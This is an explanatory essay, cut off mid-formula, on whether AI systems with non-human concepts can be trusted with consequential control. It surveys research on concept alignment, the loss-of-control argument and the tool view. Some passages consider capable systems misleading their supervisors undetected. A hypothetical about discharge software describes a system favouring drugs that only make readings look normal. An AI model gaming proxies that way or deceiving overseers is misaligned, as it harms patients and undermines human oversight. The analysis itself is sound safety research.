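# Whether AI systems that do not share human concepts can be trusted with control over consequential systems

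## The question and the two answers to it

When a self-driving car approaches someone at the edge of the road, software decides whether to brake. A human driver used to make that decision, using knowledge that no driving manual contains, such as that people cross where it suits them and that a ball rolling into the road often has a child behind it. The software's concept of a pedestrian comes largely from data. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-driving Uber that killed a jaywalking pedestrian, and attributes the death to the system having no concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk.

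What does a system have to understand before people can reasonably trust it to control a car's brakes? One answer is that it must know what people mean by a pedestrian, including in odd cases, because it will eventually meet one. The other is that it only needs to stop in time on roads the operator has chosen, which engineers can test. The same question arises for software that monitors hospital patients, balances power grids, defends computer networks or does AI research. Those who give the first answer fear that people will lose control of things they care about if they hand over enough of these decisions. Those who give the second regard AI as a tool that people direct, limit and answer for, whatever goes on inside it.

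### The terms

A concept is a way of sorting things that a person or system uses to recognise cases and draw conclusions about them. In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called it "a fundamental unit of thought" that is related to other concepts, some closely and some distantly. Someone with the concept of a pedestrian can recognise pedestrians and knows roughly what they will do next.

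A person and a system share a concept when they sort cases the same way, including unusual ones, and draw the same main conclusions. Unusual cases matter because two parties can use the same word for years before a difference shows. Rane and colleagues give an example from child psychology. A young child and an adult watch someone pour the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. The child insists that the tall glass holds more, because the child has no concept of volume yet. Both use the word "more" and both may want to share the juice fairly, but they will still disagree about what is fair. Rane and colleagues argue from cases like this that an AI system has to share people's concepts before anyone can sensibly ask whether it shares their values.

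Concepts can be shared to different degrees. The same paper acknowledges that two people may picture different apples, and that they may differ much more over love or democracy. They manage because they have enough in common to talk through their differences. If an imperfect match ruled out trust, nobody could trust a colleague either, so the test for an AI system has to be whether the match is good enough for the decision at hand.

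Delegation means letting a system make a decision that a person would otherwise make. The principal is the person or organisation the system acts for. The car's principals are the company that runs it and, during a ride, the passenger. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a task with little or no approval of each step, so giving it one task delegates many decisions. A consequential system is one whose wrong decisions can cause serious or irreversible harm. This includes cars, power grids and hospital wards, but not chess programs.

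Control is the hardest of these words to define. Most writers on AI use it to mean control over the AI itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as people's ability to set goals that are attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, a passenger with no steering wheel is in control if she can choose where to go and reliably gets there. A company that can still switch off its AI system may have lost control if it can no longer do its work without the system.

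Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer set the goals that matter to them and reliably achieve them. It can happen passively, through reliance on AI, or actively, when the system works against oversight. The passive kind does not require an AI that seeks power, and Chin and colleagues hold that it can happen with AI far below superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field). Their definition also covers much ordinary technology, and they say that such losses have existed for a long time. For that reason, they ask who has lost control and at what level. For example, the operator of a car fleet may be getting exactly what it wants while pedestrians are not.

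### What it means that nobody built the concepts in

Developers of trained systems choose a measure of success, run the system on examples, and let an algorithm adjust the numbers inside it to raise the score, rather than writing down the categories themselves. A representation is the pattern of numbers that comes to stand for an input or an idea. The system may come to sort the world as people do if that raises the score, but nothing in the basic procedure favours the human way over another that scores just as well. Human concepts enter only through the data, and some data carry far more of them than others.

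AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Doubting the AI Mystics* (2019) recounts AlphaZero's 2017 match of a hundred chess games against Stockfish 8, then one of the strongest chess programs. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 moves a second to Stockfish's 70 million. With so little search, it must have had a very good way of telling promising moves from poor ones. It did not learn this from people, and human observers found some of its moves baffling.

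A vision network that learns from labelled pictures gets a little more information from people, roughly one word per picture. Many ways of sorting the pictures fit those words. Rane and colleagues mention a network that had learned to apply "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*, a review of a book by Mitchell, describes a graduate student's network that seemed to detect animals but was detecting blurry backgrounds, which were common in the wildlife photographs it was trained on. Blur was a proxy, meaning a quantity or category that stands in for what people meant and agrees with it in ordinary cases.

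Language models learn human distinctions in great detail from human writing, but Rane and colleagues think a model's fluent use of a word cannot settle whether it means the same thing by it as a person does. They borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a native speaker say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit or an undetached part of a rabbit, and everything the speaker does fits both. The same problem arises between people, but Rane and colleagues reply that people can rely on having similar bodies and experiences, while a language model cannot. This is a reason to doubt that the model shares human concepts, but it falls well short of showing that its concepts differ.

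The worry about concepts is therefore more serious for some of these systems than for others. AlphaZero is the clearest case of a machine with its own concepts, but it is among the least worrying because the rules of chess define a win exactly and a lost game hurts nobody. The vision network is more worrying because its mistakes are well documented and similar networks steer cars. The evidence of a mismatch is weakest for language models, but people are also most tempted to assume that these models share their concepts, since they take instructions and reply in plain language. They are also the systems that developers turn into agents and train further by rewarding success at tasks, so human text is no longer the only thing that shapes them.

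### The loss-of-control argument

The argument that delegating to systems with different concepts leads to loss of control has five premises.

1. Trained systems form their own concepts, which need not match human ones.
2. People state instructions and safety rules in human concepts, so a mismatch yields wrong decisions, mostly in unusual cases.
3. The people who supervise a system may not see the mismatch.
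4. Reliance on the system grows and is hard to reverse.
5. The systems concerned are consequential.

If the first two premises hold for the car, its makers told it to avoid pedestrians, but its category of pedestrian leaves some of them out. The account of driving that Mitchell gave on the Lex Fridman Podcast explains why such errors are concentrated in unusual cases. Most drives involve nothing surprising, and the software handles them well. But there is no end to the rare things that can happen on a road, so the training data cannot include them all, and a system without common sense has no other way to handle the ones left out.

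This also supports the third premise. If the car's category and the human one agree on every ordinary street, a long record of good driving there is little evidence of how the car will behave elsewhere. A more ambitious version of the argument concerns systems whose concepts go beyond human ones. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) compares these systems' supervisors to people in the year 500 listening to a modern physicist explain a box of electronics. They would struggle to follow even an honest explanation, and the physicist could easily mislead them without being caught.

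The argument needs the fourth premise to get from accidents to loss of control. Without it, the other premises (1 to 3 and 5) predict harm, perhaps terrible harm, after which people would withdraw the system or repair it, just as they take the stairs when a lift is faulty. They would lose the ability to get what they want only if they had meanwhile let the alternatives to the system decay. An opponent could therefore accept all the claims about alien concepts and still reject the conclusion by rejecting the fourth premise.

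### The tool view

The opposing position has four premises.

1. AI has no purposes but those that people give it.
2. People set its task, its permissions and its limits.
3. People can limit and test it without sharing its concepts.
4. People answer for its use and can withdraw it.

Defenders of the tool view can accept that trained systems sort the world in their own way. They can grant that AlphaZero is strange and point out that people have not lost control of chess. In the case of the car, they would argue that the operator chose the task and the streets, that engineers can measure stopping distances without a theory of how the car represents pedestrians, and that if the car does badly, the operator must answer for it and take it off the road.

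Mitchell, who did more than most to publicise what AI fails to understand, gave one of the better illustrations of the third premise. She told Fridman that cars able to go anywhere were a very long way off, and that "self-driving" would come to mean something else. Certain areas would get the sensors and maps that the cars need, and the cars would drive well there without full common sense, provided pedestrians did not interfere with them too much. This approach controls the cars by limiting where they drive, and does not require them to share human concepts. The proviso is a large one, however, because jaywalkers could still create situations that require common sense.

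She was less sure about the first premise. She said that when a face-recognition system works badly on darker skin, the agency does not lie with the algorithm, and she pointed to things like the training data and the cameras. But she thought Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about advanced AI, was describing a machine that makes the decisions itself and has something like values. That seemed to her a different kind of thing, though she found it hard to say whether the difference was only one of degree. AI agents raise the same doubt in practice, because whoever assigns a task leaves the agent to choose the steps.

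The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail that AI remains a tool. The AI researcher Yann LeCun is similarly optimistic, but for different reasons. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) reports that he expects gradual development and countermeasures to keep the risks manageable. The two lists conflict most sharply over whether people can withdraw a system they have come to depend on, or whether after a time they largely cannot.

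### Who made the argument about concepts, and when

Kaj Sotala, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, began with a hopeful view. In a workshop paper whose abstract MIRI published, he observed that an autonomous AI may need to act on fuzzy concepts such as well-being or rights, which nobody can define formally. He suggested that the brain forms concepts by a fairly small set of rules, so a machine using similar rules might arrive at similar concepts. In *The Problem of Alien Concepts* (Sotala, 2015), published on 17 April, he considered what happens if a machine starts with human concepts and outgrows them, so that a rule written in the old concepts no longer makes clear what it forbids. He followed it two days later with *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (2015).

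Mitchell started instead from what machines lacked. Her *New York Times* essay of November 2018, reprinted as *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2019), collected examples of failures: translation software that mistook a pig's pen for a writing pen, and game-playing programs that failed when someone changed the background colour. In the interview she added a program that had mastered the video game Breakout but failed when researchers moved the paddle up a couple of pixels. She said it had never learned the concept of a paddle. Some of these examples are now dated, but the essay's warning about control is more general. The greatest danger with AI systems, she wrote, is that "we will trust them too much and give them too much autonomy" without grasping their limitations.

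Russell imagined a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell (2019) replied in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* that no machine could have general intelligence without also having common sense, values and social judgment. She admitted that she could not prove this. Writing three years before ChatGPT's release, she thought such machines were many decades or even centuries away.

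The disagreement between Sotala and Mitchell matters a great deal for the first premise. If Mitchell is right, a system's concepts should move closer to ours as it becomes more generally intelligent, and the danger is in trusting it too early. Sotala worries that a capable enough system will leave human concepts behind, in which case the danger grows with its ability.

In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed what he calls concept extrapolation, or how a system should extend a concept it learned in some situations to new ones. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay on a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, responds to the fear that AIs will turn out "too alien to be safe". AI companies now cover loss of control in their safety policies. Chin and colleagues list Google DeepMind, xAI,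 NAVER and Meta among them, and say Meta's 2026 policy concentrates on failures in the ability to understand and oversee AI systems.

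## How trained systems form concepts, and how far these match ours

The loss-of-control argument begins with the claim that trained systems form their own concepts, which need not match human ones. Simple arithmetic is enough to show that the two can differ. Experiments are needed to find out whether they match in practice, and the answer depends heavily on the concept.

### From examples to a category

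Training starts with examples and the answers developers want for them. In a simplified example, a car's software receives only two facts about a patch of road: whether something person-shaped is there, and whether the patch has crosswalk stripes. Each fact is 1 for yes or 0 for no. The software multiplies each fact by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability that the patch contains a pedestrian. A total of 0 gives 50%, 4 gives 98% and −4 gives 2%.

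Before training, the weights and the constant are all 0, so the software answers 50% to everything. The first example is a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The correct answer is 100%, and the gap between that and 50% is the error signal. The training algorithm raises every weight that would have pushed the answer up. Both facts were present, so both weights rise by the same amount. The next example is an empty stretch of road, where the correct answer is 0%. Neither fact was present, so the algorithm leaves the weights alone and lowers the constant. After many rounds, both weights might be 4 and the constant −4. The software now answers 98% for pedestrians on crosswalks and 2% for empty road, which is accurate enough to satisfy its developers.

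However, the training examples included no jaywalkers. A person-shaped thing with no stripes under it gets a total of 0, so the software answers 50%. Other weights would have done equally well in training and treated the jaywalker quite differently (the constant is −4 in every row):

| Weight on person shape | Weight on stripes | Pedestrian on crosswalk | Empty road | Jaywalker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
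| 4 | 4 | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| 8 | 0 | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| 0 | 8 | 98% | 2% | 2% |

Only the second row resembles the human concept of a pedestrian, and the third is just a stripe detector. But all three give the same answers on the training examples, so the error signal is the same for each. The algorithm has tendencies, such as splitting credit evenly between facts that always occur together, that make some categories more likely than others, but nobody designed them to favour human categories. Adding pictures of jaywalkers would fix this particular problem, but a real street has thousands of features, and some of them will coincide in any collection of pictures. Even after millions of games, the strongest Go programs misjudged one rare arrangement of stones.

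A real network computes its own intermediate quantities from pixels or words, layer by layer, instead of being given facts like "person-shaped". Training adjusts the weights in all the layers together. The network turns a picture into a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with a thousand dimensions. The final weights define a direction in that space, and the further along it a picture lies, the higher the probability the network assigns to a pedestrian. Such a direction is the closest thing in the network to a concept.

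Researchers can study how concepts form by comparing saved copies of a model from different stages of training. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) did this with 57 copies of OLMo-7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. It grouped words according to the model's representations and compared the groups with broad human categories such as furniture and birds. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, agreement rose from nearly 0 to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, then rose only slowly.

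### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a 1990s research project that trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. One model produced rules that doctors could read, and one rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

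Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospital staff often sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The care was so effective that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Suppose, for example, that 10% of patients without asthma die under ordinary care, that asthma would double this to 20%, and that intensive care prevents three quarters of the deaths among asthmatic patients. The records will then show death rates of 10% for patients without asthma and 5% for those with it. A model that predicts these records accurately has to give asthmatic patients the lower risk.

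The doctors used "risk" to mean the danger to a patient if the hospital sends her home, but the model learned the risk to a patient who receives the care that such patients usually get. This proxy matches the doctors' concept for most people but fails for patients whose danger the staff had already recognised. More records from the same hospitals would only have strengthened the rule the model learned, and the rule would have passed a test on new patients there.

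The most accurate model in the project was a neural network. The researchers decided against using it on patients because they could not tell whether it had also learned the asthma rule, or similar rules that nobody had spotted. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that displays the effect of each factor separately. It showed the same pattern for asthma, but they could see the mistake and remove it.

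### How to measure a match

Psychologists developed a method for studying people's concepts that also works on machines. It is a better test than asking a system to define its words, since a definition only consists of more words. They show someone three objects and ask which is the odd one out. Given a lizard, a dog and a fern, most people would pick the fern, which implies that they consider the lizard and the dog the most similar pair. Enough of these choices reveal how a person sorts things without anyone having to put it into words.

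To get the same choice from a network, researchers take its representations of the three objects, a, b and c, and compute the similarity of each pair as a dot product. That means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results:

s(a, b) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

A function called softmax then turns the three similarities into probabilities. The probability that a and b are the closest pair, so that c is the odd one out, is

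P(a, b) = exp(s(a, b)) / [exp(s(a, b)) + exp(s(a, c)) + exp(s(b, c))]

where exp(s) is the number 2.718… raised to the power s.

Suppose a network represents each object with two numbers, the first for how animal-like it is and the second for how green and textured it is. A lizard is (1, 1), a dog is (1, 0) and a fern is (0, 2).

| Pair | Similarity | exp | Probability of being the closest pair | Odd one out |
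|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard, fern | 2 | 7.39 | 67% | Dog |
| Lizard, dog | 1 | 2.72 | 24% | Fern |
| Dog, fern | 0 | 1.00 | 9% | Lizard |

The network's most likely answer is the dog, because it gives greenness too much weight. If we double the first number for every object and halve the second, the similarity of lizard and dog becomes 4, that of lizard and fern becomes 0.5, and that of dog and fern stays at 0. The probability that the fern is the odd one out rises to 95%. The network already had the information about animals but gave it too little weight.

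The usual score is the share of triplets on which the network's answer matches the human one. Guessing would score 33.3%. Because people disagree, researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the best score that this disagreement allows. For THINGS, a widely used database of 1,854 everyday objects, the ceiling is about 67%.

Representational similarity analysis measures how similar every pair of objects in a set is, first according to a network and then according to people, and checks whether the two rankings of pairs agree. In the example, the network ranks lizard and fern first, lizard and dog second, and dog and fern last. A person would probably swap the first two, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. The full set of THINGS objects gives about 1.7 million pairs. Because the method uses only similarities, it can also compare a network with a brain scan, even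 though the two have no units in common.

Probing tests whether a representation contains a particular concept. Researchers take the network's internal numbers for a set of labelled pictures, train a small classifier to predict the labels from those numbers, and test it on other pictures. Success shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the network relies on it. In the lizard example, a probe would separate animals from plants perfectly using the first number, although the network grouped the lizard with the fern. Supervisors who try to identify a model's concepts from its internal numbers may likewise find concepts that the model does not rely on.

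### Pictures and objects

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, found that a vision network represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. To see how general the problem was, they collected odd-one-out judgements from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. Some contained broadly different things, some required fine distinctions within one category, and some tested the boundary between categories.

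They then tried to repair the networks. They first reweighted a large vision model's representations to fit human choices on the THINGS objects, much as in the arithmetic above but with many more numbers. This adjusted model, the teacher, reached 61.7% on THINGS. They used it to generate odd-one-out answers for a far larger collection of photographs, and trained other networks on those answers. The ranges below cover the networks they tested.

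| Kind of triplet | Match with people before | Agreement among people | Match with people after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36.1–57.4% | 61.9% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Distinctions within a category | 46.0–62.9% | 65.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Category boundaries | 70.4–93.7% | 89.2% | up to 93.2% |

Before the repair, the networks were good at telling categories apart, which many of them had been trained to do. They were much worse at seeing how categories relate, which their training had not rewarded. The weakest did little better than guessing on whether a dog goes with a fish or with something inanimate. After the repair, the networks matched the majority answer more often than individual people did, because they had been trained to give the typical answer and so had fewer quirks than an individual.

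The repaired networks also tended to be less certain about the triplets that people took longer over. On the broad triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and human response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. The networks improved at ordinary tasks too. When Muttenthaler and colleagues had them classify new pictures from a single labelled example of each class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. So human concepts do not seem to make a vision system worse, and developers have a practical reason to train for them. Two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did only as well as the better unrepaired networks or slightly better, so adding language to the training did not solve the problem by itself.

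In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested how language models compare objects that they know mainly from text. They gave GPT-3.5 about 4.7 million odd-one-out questions on the THINGS objects, using written descriptions, and gave Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the same number, using pictures. They compared the answers with 4.7 million human ones. From each set of answers they extracted the 66 dimensions that best explained the choices, such as how much an object has to do with animals or food.

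Of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions, 31 correlated strongly (above 0.4) with a human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. The match was good for animals, food, vehicles and technology. Objects' positions on the dimensions also correctly predicted which of 18 categories they belonged to in 83.4% of cases for GPT-3.5, 78.3% for Gemini and 87.1% for humans.

People had dimensions for white, red, black, tubular and spherical things, which the models mostly lacked, though Gemini had some for shape. The models drew finer distinctions than people did, such as one between livestock and wild animals. People also drew on more considerations at a time. Du and colleagues needed 7 to 13 dimensions per object to account for nearly all of people's choices, but only 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5's and 2 to 10 for Gemini's. In one case, a person grouped objects because they were red and the model grouped them because they were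 protective. The model's choice was sensible, but it would not suit someone who had asked for the red objects.

Both models are several generations old, and GPT-3.5 was not given the pictures, so its insensitivity to colour is weak evidence about current systems. GPT-4 still differed notably from people in a smaller check on 2,171 triplets.

### Words

Objects are a small part of what people have concepts for. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied about 4,442 words, including abstract ones. In existing surveys, people had rated these words on scales such as how exciting the thing is, how strongly they experience it by smell, or how much they use their torso in dealing with it. The researchers gave matching instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini.

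The study used a demanding test, which was whether a model's ratings on each scale resembled an individual person's as closely as another person's did. It compared four models on seven scales that did not refer to the senses or to movement, and found no shortfall in 16 of the 28 comparisons. The models did as well in only 4 of 24 comparisons on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. GPT-4 accounted for all of these sensory and movement successes, and it matched people on all seven of the other scales. Models that had trained on pictures also came closer to people on the visual scales. These results fit the simple explanation that systems match people where they have had similar material to learn from, since language carries a lot of information about feelings and rather little about moving the body.

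Shani and colleagues report less encouraging results from comparing more than 40 language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. Groups formed from the models' representations overlapped well with human categories, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Model size made little difference, and BERT, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60. The models matched people less well on how typical each item is of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. The correlation between human typicality ratings and how close each item lay to its category name in a model's representations was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most modern chatbot-style models.

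They explain the difference by a trade-off between compression and meaning. Sorting things into categories saves effort but loses detail, and their score adds up the two costs:

cost = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is how many bits of information a category preserves about an item. With eight items in two equal categories, it takes 3 bits to identify an item but only 2 once its category is known, so the complexity is 1 bit. Distortion is how widely the items in a category are spread around their average, and β is the weight distortion gets when it is added to complexity. Putting each item in its own category removes all distortion but raises complexity to the full 3 bits. The models' groups had a lower total than human categories did. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models tend towards efficient compression, while people keep less tidy categories that are more useful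 for flexible thinking.

Part of this gap may come from the method. The researchers formed the models' groups with an algorithm that minimises the spread within groups, which is what distortion measures, so those groups had an advantage over categories that people developed for other purposes. The typicality result does not have this problem, but it depends on examining the models' representations rather than asking them questions. Xu and colleagues asked the models directly and got much more human answers.

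The two findings are compatible, because a model can predict what people would say about robins without organizing birds that way itself. Trust depends first on the answers. But if a system arrives at human answers differently from people, we have less reason to expect human answers to questions that nobody has tried.

### Whether concepts converge as systems improve

If mismatches come from limited data and limited ability, they should disappear as systems improve. Two hypotheses predict something like this, and people often cite them as reasons not to worry about alien concepts.

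According to *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that basic features of the world lead almost every kind of mind to the same concepts. Wentworth reasons that most details of a thing don't affect anything far away from it. A gas has an astronomical number of molecules, but predicting how it will push a piston requires little more than its temperature and volume. Any system that has to predict pistons will therefore benefit from a concept of temperature, whoever built it and whatever it runs on.

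Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as neural networks grow and are trained on more data, their representations converge on a common model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms.

The original evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, Huh and colleagues found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model. For its caption, they found the ten most similar captions according to a language model. The score was the share of the ten that the two lists had in common. Better language models had higher scores, which looked like convergence.

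Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, reran the test with far more pictures. They were concerned that two models may agree on a small collection only because there is little to choose from. If the collection contains two cars, each model will match one with the other. In a collection of millions, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they show that the models organise cars differently.

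With the original 1,024 items, a typical pairing of a text model with a picture model scored 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, where chance would give about 0.01. With 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of models that both used text, or both used pictures, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger collection, so its size does not explain the fall. When the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement between text and picture models held steady as the collection grew. The models agree on which items are cars, for example, but differ on which cars are most alike.

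The trend with ability did not hold up well either. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, on tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer and stronger ones did not follow the trend seen in older ones. The trend partly continued on two simpler language tests. Longer captions narrowed the gap only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions cannot fully explain it.

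Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different fault in the evidence. Several popular similarity scores rise with model size, even when the models have nothing in common. Representations with more dimensions overlap more by accident. Deeper models also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that each picture got the wrong caption, and measuring how high the scores still were. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. Agreement about which items are near neighbours remained, and they propose that this is what networks converge on.

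Koepke and colleagues reply that this is a loose definition of "near". Ten neighbours out of about a thousand is the nearest 1%, a range in which they also found agreement, and that agreement reflects broad categories. If so, the two papers describe the same limited overlap. That would also explain how *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) can call the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" while admitting that there is no consensus on what the models are converging towards. There is overwhelming evidence that networks resemble each other more than they would by chance, but it does not show that they are converging on one representation. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests describing what two models share by listing which tests of similarity they pass, which seems more useful than arguing over a single score.

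Another problem for the question of trust is that these tests compare machines with other machines, and two networks could agree perfectly while both differ from people. The networks also learn from photographs people took and sentences people wrote, so any agreement may come from the human source rather than from the structure of the world. This weakens the tests as evidence for Wentworth's hypothesis, which is supposed to hold for minds of almost any origin. AlphaZero, which learned without human data, would be a better test case.

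Comparisons with brains help with the first problem, though not with the second. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains and networks reflect the same reality, whatever makes networks more alike should also make them more like brains. There is some evidence that networks resemble brains. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that representations learned from text alone predict human judgements and correspond closely to brain activity. Du and colleagues found that Gemini's dimensions did about 85% as well as human ones at matching patterns of activity across the brain, and GPT-3.5's about 60%.

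*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* points out that if the world favours certain concepts, and people have not discovered them all, a system that learns the world better will move away from human concepts. The essay predicts this for physics and mathematics, where people themselves keep replacing old concepts with better ones, but not for dogs and chairs, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use. It also predicts that systems will invent concepts for particular tasks, much as people invented the pawn when they invented chess. So Sotala's worry that capable systems will outgrow human concepts still applies even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true.

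### Concepts that depend on the thinker

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the natural abstraction hypothesis but accepts a good deal of it. In 2022, he wrote that the thoughts inside a language model were probably so alien that nothing in them would translate well into human ones. By 2024, he expected a machine to have recognisable thoughts about electrons, because any good predictor of the world has to deal with them. He expected concepts to do with action to match ours less well, and what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the make-up of whoever is thinking, to match worst.

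His example is "easy to understand". When we call a proof easy, we mean that it is easy for people, who have short memories and get tired. A machine that has nothing like effort may not need this concept. It might sort problems by which of its methods work on them, or just by whether it can predict them. If its makers then told it to keep its plans easy to understand, the instruction would not match any category it uses.

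Yudkowsky counts both human values and corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction, as reflective concepts. This is plausible for values, since much of what people care about is how things feel to them and whether they control their own lives. If he is right, AI systems' concepts will match ours least where safety depends on the match, and finding a good match on concepts like dogs and furniture will be falsely reassuring.

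One reply is that a machine that predicts people needs their reflective concepts to do so. A language model that writes for ten-year-olds has to predict what they find easy, whether or not anything is ever hard for the model. The study by Xu and colleagues gives this some support. When asked how exciting people find each word, GPT-4 predicted this about as well as one person predicts another, although it presumably does not feel excitement itself. Another reply is that the difference is one of degree, since human brains also differ from one another.

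The first reply is a good answer to the claim that a machine would lack the concept entirely, but a weaker reason for trust, because a system may represent a human concept without using it to decide what to do. A colour-blind decorator can learn which paints his clients call red and still fail to notice a red warning light. As for degree, nobody has said how much difference is too much. A mismatch that would only annoy a colleague could be dangerous in a system that acts faster than anyone can correct it.

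### Where the match is good, poor or unknown

The concepts of trained systems match ours best for everyday kinds of things, such as animals, food and vehicles, and for the boundaries between them. A pedestrian standing in plain view belongs in this group. GPT-4 also predicts well how people feel about words. These results are evidence against the claim that trained systems are entirely alien.

The match between trained systems' concepts and ours is poorer for grouping things by colour and shape, for anything to do with moving one's body, and for which members of a category are typical. Unadjusted vision networks are also poor at capturing broad relations, such as which things are animate. Muttenthaler and colleagues show that developers can repair this last mismatch by training on human judgements. They add that their method ignores context and cultural differences, and that human judgement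 has flaws that developers might not want to copy.

Agreement between networks and people on unusual cases is largely untested. The odd-one-out judgements on THINGS use a single picture or description of each kind of object, so they cannot show whether a network and a person would agree about an unusual example, such as a pedestrian wheeling a bicycle across a dark road. The work on convergence has a similar gap. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) notes that earlier studies established agreement over groups of pictures or sentences, not individual ones. A shared concept has to cover unusual cases, so even the good results above do not show that a concept is shared.

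The studies also provide little evidence about the concepts people use to give orders. An instruction to an agent is likely to involve what counts as permitted, harmful, urgent or finished, and an odd-one-out test on household objects does not show how a system makes those judgments about actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored among models that predict the results of actions. In any case, outsiders cannot inspect the most capable systems. Shani and colleagues had to leave out GPT-5 and Claude because their method needs access to a model's internal representations, which the companies do not provide.

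## How a difference in concepts becomes a wrong decision

A mismatch between a system's concepts and human ones does no harm until someone relies on the system to act. Suppose a hospital tells its software to send patients home once they are well enough. "Well enough" is a human concept that no sensor measures, so the software uses the closest measure it has, a full day of normal readings for pulse, temperature and blood pressure. For most patients the two agree, so the hospital is happy with the results.

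Software that uses a patient's readings to judge whether he can go home may wrongly discharge an unusual patient, such as a man with normal readings who has become confused and lives alone. A nurse with the same instruction would keep him in, because she knows what the instruction is for. Pressure to score well can also make the readings a poor guide. If the hospital rewards the software for the number of patients it discharges, and also lets it recommend treatments, the software may come to favour drugs that steady the readings without curing anyone. This can happen even when all the patients are ordinary, because the search for a high score leads to treatments that make sick patients' readings look normal.

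Economists call it a principal–agent problem when someone acting on another's behalf may not serve that person's interests. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems with poorly or incompletely defined objectives. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that incomplete goals are especially troublesome in situations the designers did not foresee. Written employment contracts also leave gaps, but an employee can usually fill them with what both sides take for granted, whereas an AI system with different concepts may fill the gaps in its objectives differently.

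### Learning the wrong values from what people do

Developers could try to avoid the problem by using inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do, instead of writing the goal down. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, showed that a difference in concepts can still lead the system to infer the wrong goal.

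The standard method uses Bayes' rule:

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) × P(R) / P(ζ)

Here ζ is the path the person took and R is a guess about their values, in the form of a number for how good each outcome is to them. P(R) is how plausible the guess was beforehand. P(ζ | R) is the probability that someone with those values would take that path, which the method finds by multiplying together the probabilities of the individual steps:

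P(ζ | R) = π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

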